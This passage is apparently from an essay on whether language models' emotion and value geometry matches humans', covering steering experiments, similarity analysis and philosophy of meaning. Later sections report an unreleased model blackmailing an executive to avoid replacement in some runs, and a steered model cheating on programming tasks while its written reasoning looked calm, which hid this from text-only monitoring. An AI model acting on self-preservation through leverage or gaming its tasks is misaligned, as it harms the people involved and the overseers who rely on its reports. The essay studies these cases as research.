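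A further test avoids both problems. Yu and colleagues took the vector that runs from authority to care, chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, and measured the vector's effect on answers to a different questionnaire, about Schwartz's values. They also corrected for any general tendency to give high ratings. Pushing towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader groups of values, 64 of 84 effects (76%) went in the predicted direction. The six outcomes overlap, so counting models is fairer than counting effects. All six outcomes moved as predicted in eight of the 14 models, but none did in the base version of Mistral-7B. Answers to a single question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only four models. This is moderate evidence that some models connect moral concepts with values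 in the way psychologists expect.

Questionnaires can also share wording with the material that produced the vectors. For example, Han and colleagues produced their prompted vectors using instructions that defined stimulation as "excitement, novelty, and challenge in life". Schwartz's questionnaire describes people who hold the same values, so a vector could raise the score by promoting words from the definition.

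Han and colleagues' results suggest that wording and instruction-following account for part of the effect. Across five languages, the prompted vectors raised scores on the six-point questionnaire by an average of 2.21 points. After the researchers removed the part these vectors shared with vectors from ordinary, unprompted answers, the remainder still raised scores by 1.62 points, or 73% as much. With free-form answers, this remainder kept only half of the effect. They also found that what prompting adds to the vectors is similar for all ten values and makes models more likely to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. A vector labelled "benevolence" can therefore change an answer for reasons largely unrelated to benevolence.

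Vectors from English text also worked on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so shared wording is not the whole explanation. In a separate benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations, steering towards power increased both and steering towards benevolence decreased both. This behaviour is harder to produce by echoing a questionnaire.

### Control without a human-like map

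The values study contains the clearest evidence that steering does not need human-like geometry. For each method, the table shows how closely it matches the Schwartz circle and how many percentage points more often the model chose the answer expressing the steered value.

| Method | Qwen: match | Qwen: increase | Llama: match | Llama: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
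| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, OPT steered about as well as SphericalSteer, although its vectors barely resembled the circle. On Llama, the three methods that matched the circle most closely steered far better than the others, but all three rely on the same kind of mean difference, which may suit Llama for some other reason. ODESteer matched the circle much more closely than COLD-Steer on Llama but steered slightly less well.

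Two models could respond identically to every steering vector in an experiment and still have very different similarity matrices. Suppose that in both models, the later layers use only the first entry of an activation to determine how favorably the model rates something. In one model, the vectors for joy and delight are both (1, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1. In the other, they are (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), so their cosine is about 0.04. Adding either vector raises the rating by the same amount in both models.

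Claiming that a geometry affects what a model does is different from claiming that a vector does. It requires evidence that changing the relations between concepts would change the model's behavior, even if the model could still detect every concept.

### Moving around the week

The best evidence that geometry itself affects behaviour comes from simpler concepts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The model's answer probabilities also formed a loop, because the days next to the correct one got most of the remaining probability.

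They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. When the path followed the loop, the most likely answer passed through the days in between. When the path was a straight line, as in ordinary steering, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. Distances along the loop correlated at 0.99 with distances between the answer probabilities, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For questions about ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

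This suggests that a straight-line distance or a cosine can be the wrong measure even when the geometry matters. However, the loop was drawn through the averages for all seven days, so following it meant visiting activations that normally produce those days. A loop through the days in alphabetical order would also have produced each day as it passed. The orderly distances are stronger evidence, though the experiment used layer 28 of 32, where the model's answer may already be largely determined.

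A model that represents weekdays in a circle doesn't necessarily answer questions about them by moving around that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama answers such questions with base-10 addition, and notes that little work has tested the causal role of geometry in behaviour. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which studied how models represent numbers with different numbers of digits, found that the computation happened before the layer with the clearest geometry, while the geometry was still forming. Studies of emotions and values often choose the layer where the concepts are clearest, so they could be measuring the geometry after the model has finished using it.

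### The missing experiment

A direct test for emotions would rearrange the vectors while keeping every emotion detectable. Researchers could take the part of each activation that lies in the space of the emotion vectors and apply an invertible transformation M to it:

h′ = h + (M − I)Ph

where P keeps only the emotion part and I leaves an activation unchanged. Because M is invertible, the model loses no information, and a suitably adjusted probe would detect each emotion as well as before. But M could bring guilt close to pride and move it away from shame. The researchers would then check whether the model's inferences changed to match, for example whether it now expected a guilty person to seek attention instead of avoiding it.

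Later layers were trained on the old directions, so moving guilt towards pride's old position would disrupt them even if distances had no effect of their own. A rotation of similar size would be a useful control because it also changes the directions but preserves every distance. If the rotation did as much damage, the changed directions would be the better explanation.

Retraining the later layers to use the new directions would give a cleaner comparison. Braun, Grant and Saxe showed that this can restore a linear network's original outputs exactly, so two copies of a network could behave identically with different geometries. The copies might then behave differently only when they learned something new. If a simple linear readout learns from an example of joy with activation a, its weights change in proportion to a, so its response to an example of delight with activation b changes in proportion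 to a · b. The similarity between the activations therefore determines how much learning about joy affects the response to delight. Researchers could train both copies on a new fact about guilt and test whether one generalizes it to shame and the other to pride. No published study appears to have done this for emotions or values.

David and Fomin (2026) come closest in *Context Is King*, again with the days of the week. They told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, such as Wednesday followed by Monday. They then compared the activations just before the answer with the scrambled order and with the usual one. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average RSA score was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. With a different instruction, the same seven days formed a branching tree instead of a loop.

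They also replaced the activation for one day with that for another. The model then answered with the day that followed the second day in the scrambled order, so it used information in these activations to answer. The effect was clear only in the larger models. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the usual order of the week remained stronger than the scrambled one.

This experiment changed the relations between concepts while the model could still identify the concepts themselves, and the model's inferences changed with those relations. But the prompt changed both the geometry and the correct answers, so it could have changed the inferences independently of the geometry. Swapping one day's activation for another's shows that the model uses the activation to identify the day, but not that it uses the distances between days. Weekdays also have a definite order that a prompt can redefine in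 one sentence, whereas the relations between guilt, shame and pride are matters of degree.

The result also makes it harder to find a model's emotion map. The activations followed the ordinary week at the word for the day, and followed the new order only by the end of the sentence. Similarly, a map extracted from short stories might differ from the one a model uses when a conversation tells it that two feelings are related in a different way.

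## What a true match would and would not show

Suppose later work settled every doubt raised so far, and a model's map of emotions and values matched people's in full detail, on new words and new texts. That match alone would not show that the model means what we mean by "fear", understands it, feels it, or shares our values. Each of these conclusions needs a further premise, and some of the premises are much easier to defend than others.

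### Whether matching distances make matching meanings

Philosophers call what a concept means its *content*. The idea that content is related to similarity goes back, according to Durstewitz, to David Hume's principle of association by resemblance. The philosopher Paul Churchland applied it to neural networks, arguing that concepts closer together in a network's activation space are more similar in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this makes sense only within a single space. They argued that to compare concepts in two minds, we would first have to know that the dimensions of the two spaces mean the same thing, which already assumes the sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

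Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two spaces can be compared without comparing their dimensions. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they are at the same distances from the other points in their own spaces. They measured this by correlating the distances in two networks, which is essentially the method that neuroscientists named representational similarity analysis (RSA) ten years later.

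Small networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light readings in one of four formats, like species with different eyes. Among networks that shared a format but started from different random weights, the learned distances between colours all correlated above 0.87. Across three of the formats, the correlations were above 0.8, but the distances in those formats already correlated at about 0.6 or more before training. The fourth format, which did little more than number the samples, was almost unrelated to the others, and its networks matched the rest somewhat less well. All the networks also learned the same five labels, so training strongly favoured grouping the colours alike.

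Churchland treated the result as a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question. In an activation space each dimension is a neuron, whereas a theory of meaning needs dimensions such as hardness or animacy. Matching activation spaces might explain how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but not how people with different beliefs can share a concept. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The two match on every dimension they share, but we would hesitate to say they have similar concepts of a rock.

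The example is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell if the table of distances includes turtles and other animals, because one person's concept of a rock would then lie unexpectedly close to the animals. The objection still applies to comparisons that use short lists and few scales, such as one of 45 emotion words on valence and arousal, but it mostly wouldn't apply to a match across enough concepts and scales.

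In their other argument, which is harder to answer, Fodor and Lepore grant the similarities but question what anyone could do with them. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a hungry tiger can look very like the same landscape without one, and much of the point of having a mind is to respond differently to the two. Things are also always similar in some respect, and a single similarity score for each pair doesn't show which respect that is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but frightened people tend to run and angry people tend to fight, and whatever explains that difference is part of what the words mean.

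Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a newer version of the similarity view. On this view, a word's meaning comes from its network of relations to other words, so two spaces capture the word alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. This fits the evidence from Gröger and colleagues that networks converge on neighbourhoods more than on overall distances. Grindrod presents the view as the picture of meaning built into language models and doesn't claim that it is right. One difficulty is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so they tend to have similar neighbours. A space that swapped them could keep nearly all its neighbourhoods and still get both words badly wrong.

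### What ties a map to the world

Even a perfect match of relations would not show what the geometry represents. The rectangle formed by joy, calm, fear and sadness in the earlier example fits four towns at the corners of a county just as well. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, says such correspondences are easy to find and notes that philosophers have worried about this since at least 1928.

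Causal theories of content offer a way to determine what a concept is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the simplest version, in which a concept means dogs because dogs cause it. A blow to the head might cause it too, so the theory needs some way to exclude the wrong causes. Fodor and Lepore argue against Churchland that if causes give the dimensions of the space their meaning, they could also give every concept its meaning directly, and a concept's position in the space would not be needed to determine what it means.

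A model trained only on text has the word "dog" in its training data but has had no contact with actual dogs. Williams retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to continue the islanders' messages from statistical patterns alone. The octopus can send a sensible-looking reply about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it cannot mean coconuts by the word because it has never encountered one.

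Philosophers have proposed several answers to this problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that some language models, particularly those tuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world needed to refer to it, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) makes a weaker claim, that models refer derivatively, through other people's language. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense (roughly, how it presents its object) and its reference (the object itself), and suggests that a model's vectors may have sense without reference.

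Williams's own answer is the most useful because researchers can test it. A structural match gives a system's states their content only if the system exploits the match. This requires that the system is doing some task, that the outcome depends on a part of the system that resembles the relevant things, and that success depends on how close the resemblance is. The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active in one location. The links between the cells mirror the distances between the locations. On several theories of navigation, the rat's brain runs through those links to find the shortest route, so the rat would get lost if they were scrambled.

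For emotions, this calls for an experiment that is still missing, in which researchers rearrange a model's emotion vectors. Williams also describes a rival explanation, that a model's map might mirror the structure of text, which mirrors the world, but only the text explains what the model does. Hollowell's tests give this explanation some support for emotion maps, because words alone produced part of the valence axis. I expect the gap between text and world to matter less for loyalty than for coconuts, though, because promises, excuses and accusations consist largely of words.

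### Using a concept in new cases

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's words refer to the world, if that is no evidence that the model understands them. This is a fair question and a reason to look for understanding directly. Someone who understands fear can say who would be afraid in an unfamiliar situation, what that person might do and what would calm them.

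Geiger and colleagues tie the content of an internal state to its causes and effects, and think questions about content are best pursued by studying generalization and prediction. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a similar working test from neuroscience. A pattern of activity counts as representing something if researchers can reliably read the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. A similarity matrix doesn't show how a system behaves or how it responds to a new case.

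Sofroniew and colleagues ran a small test of the right kind. They wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. Just before the model's reply, its activations generally pointed towards the vector for the intended emotion. This is better evidence of understanding than the valence correlation of 0.81, although the situations are few and the emotions in them are easy to infer.

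Harder tests would require a model to distinguish concepts that a good map places close together, such as envy, which is about what someone else has, and jealousy, which is about what we might lose to them. A researcher could also invent a society in which public praise is a disgrace, then ask the model who at a prize-giving will try to leave early. Swapping the relevant activations would show whether the answer depended on them. If a model handled thousands of such cases, that would be strong evidence that it understood the concepts. The evidence would be almost as strong if the model's geometry looked nothing like ours, since networks can do the same task with quite different similarity matrices.

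### Whether anything feels like anything

A reader of human text needs a good map of the emotions whether or not it has any. Sofroniew and colleagues give this as the reason such maps exist: an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a guilty character makes different choices from one who feels vindicated, so a system that predicts text does better if it keeps track of the difference. We can put the consequence in terms of odds:

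odds of feeling after the match = odds before × P(match | feeling) / P(match | no feeling)

Suppose a model with feelings would have a human-like map with probability 0.95, and a model without them with probability 0.90. Finding the map would multiply the odds that the model has feelings by about 1.06, so it would be very weak evidence. These probabilities are invented, but their ratio must be close to 1 if predicting text is enough to produce the map. The ratio could even be below 1, because a machine's feelings, if it had any, might be arranged very differently from ours.

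The Anthropic researchers claim that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. Their most striking evidence comes from a test in which an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

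The researchers do not claim that the model experiences anything, and they say its mechanisms may be very different from those in a brain. They found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the assistant's activations. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, which may be someone else's. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it planned its own move. If an active vector were enough for a feeling, the model would feel desperate whenever it read about a desperate person.

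A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between causes and effects, need not accept this. If something in the model arises after setbacks and pushes it towards desperate measures, it does part of what desperation does in us, and calling it "merely" functional assumes that playing this role isn't enough. People also feel something when they read about other people's despair. As for persistence, the Anthropic researchers point out that the model can draw on its earlier activations, so it might keep track of an emotional state without keeping it continuously active.

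I think this is a serious reply, but its support comes from the steering results and not from the geometry. It also leaves out much of human fear, which speeds the heart, narrows attention, outlasts the sentence that set it off, and is something people try to stop. Someone who thinks feeling requires a body, or particular biology, won't be persuaded by any of this, and the similarity matrix isn't evidence for either side of that disagreement.

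### Knowing what cruelty is

Cruel and kind people may relate concepts to one another in the same way, placing power far from benevolence and cruelty near contempt, and differ only in which of these they pursue. Harming people often requires understanding them. A torturer needs to tell pain from boredom, a confidence trickster needs a fine understanding of trust, and a bully needs to know what humiliates people.

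The map does record relations among values, which the usual way of teaching values to machines leaves out. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from a person's behaviour how much they value each outcome. Because the method gives every outcome a single number, it discards the hierarchical structure of the person's values. But a similarity matrix has no information about which values to act on.

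In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) make the best case for caring whether AI concepts match human ones. They argue that a system that represents the world as people do will need less correction to learn what people want, and will do less harm while learning. For example, a household robot told off for stealing candy should infer that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to try each one.

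Their theory has a simple special case. Suppose a person has rated two actions, y₁ and y₂, measured from neutral. The learner treats them as having similarity c to each other and similarity s to a new action. With similarities scaled so that each action has 1 with itself, the learner predicts that the new action will get

s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

Suppose the person has rated stealing a quarter at −40 and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −20, c is 0.5, and the new action is taking a colleague's lunch. If the learner rates the new action as similar to the other two as people do, with s at 0.6, it predicts −24. If it rates the similarity much lower, with s at 0.1, it predicts −4 and may well take the lunch.

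To test this, Wynn and colleagues collected descriptions of 50 actions, had people rate each one for morality and nine other qualities, and had others judge how similar the actions were. They built simple learning agents that chose actions and received ratings based on people's average scores. Each agent had a fixed similarity table from one of 20 language models. It learned from 25 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

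For morality, the closer a model's similarity table was to people's, the better the agent chose among unseen actions, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was also positive for eight of the other nine qualities, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.6. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because how hard an action is depends on who does it. Gradually moving any model's table towards the human one also improved the agents' performance. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because only the similarities changed.

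A control agent used a similarity table based on the length of each description. While learning about morality, it made about 594 immoral choices out of 1,000, compared with 38 for an agent with the human table. Description length is a very weak alternative to the human table, but the result does show that the wrong similarities can lead to many more immoral choices.

These agents are unusual in that the geometry certainly drives their behaviour, because they have only the table of similarities to generalize from. When Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models play a text version of the game, the effect was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.10 between a human-like table and good choices. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. A correlation that small would need about 600 independent observations to give the reported p-value of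 0.013, so the analysis must have counted repeated runs of the same nine models as independent.

The formula also shows why having human-like similarities is not the same as holding values. If a teacher who approves of theft reversed the sign of every rating, every prediction would reverse too. The learner with human-like similarities would then predict +24 for taking the lunch, and it would learn the pro-theft ratings faster than the learner with less human-like similarities. Wynn and colleagues built their agents to seek high ratings and gave them ratings from ordinary people, so the agents' good motives came from the experimental design rather than from their representations. They describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

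### Uses for an established match

A reliable match would still help people who work on models choose which probes to train. If the vectors for panic, terror and dread nearly coincide, as people would expect, one probe can cover all three, and they can spend the remaining effort on less similar emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest watching for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of bad behaviour. In one of their experiments, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more on programming tasks. Its reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the desperation.

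A match would also help people guess the side effects of steering, because their own sense of which concepts belong together would be a reasonable starting point, to be checked by experiment. The model's own similarity matrix is enough to make such guesses, whether or not it resembles ours.

The blackmail test shows why the checking matters. Adding "desperate" made blackmail more likely, and so did *reducing* "nervous", although most people would put the two emotions close together. Suppose their vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If blackmail rises with the second entry and doesn't depend on the first, then adding the "desperate" vector and subtracting the "nervous" one both increase it. The effect can also change with strength. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company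 and so lost its leverage.

Perhaps the most valuable use of a true match is finding where it fails. Once most of a model's concept map agrees with people's, the pairs of concepts that don't are worth examining one by one. Some will be noise. With 171 emotions, flagging the 1% of pairs that disagree most will always produce about 145, even if the model and people differ only by chance, so researchers would need to check which ones recur with new participants and new stories. In Durstewitz's test of free associations, the model clearly differed from people on only one concept, suicide, and anyone planning to use that model on a crisis line would want to examine that difference first.
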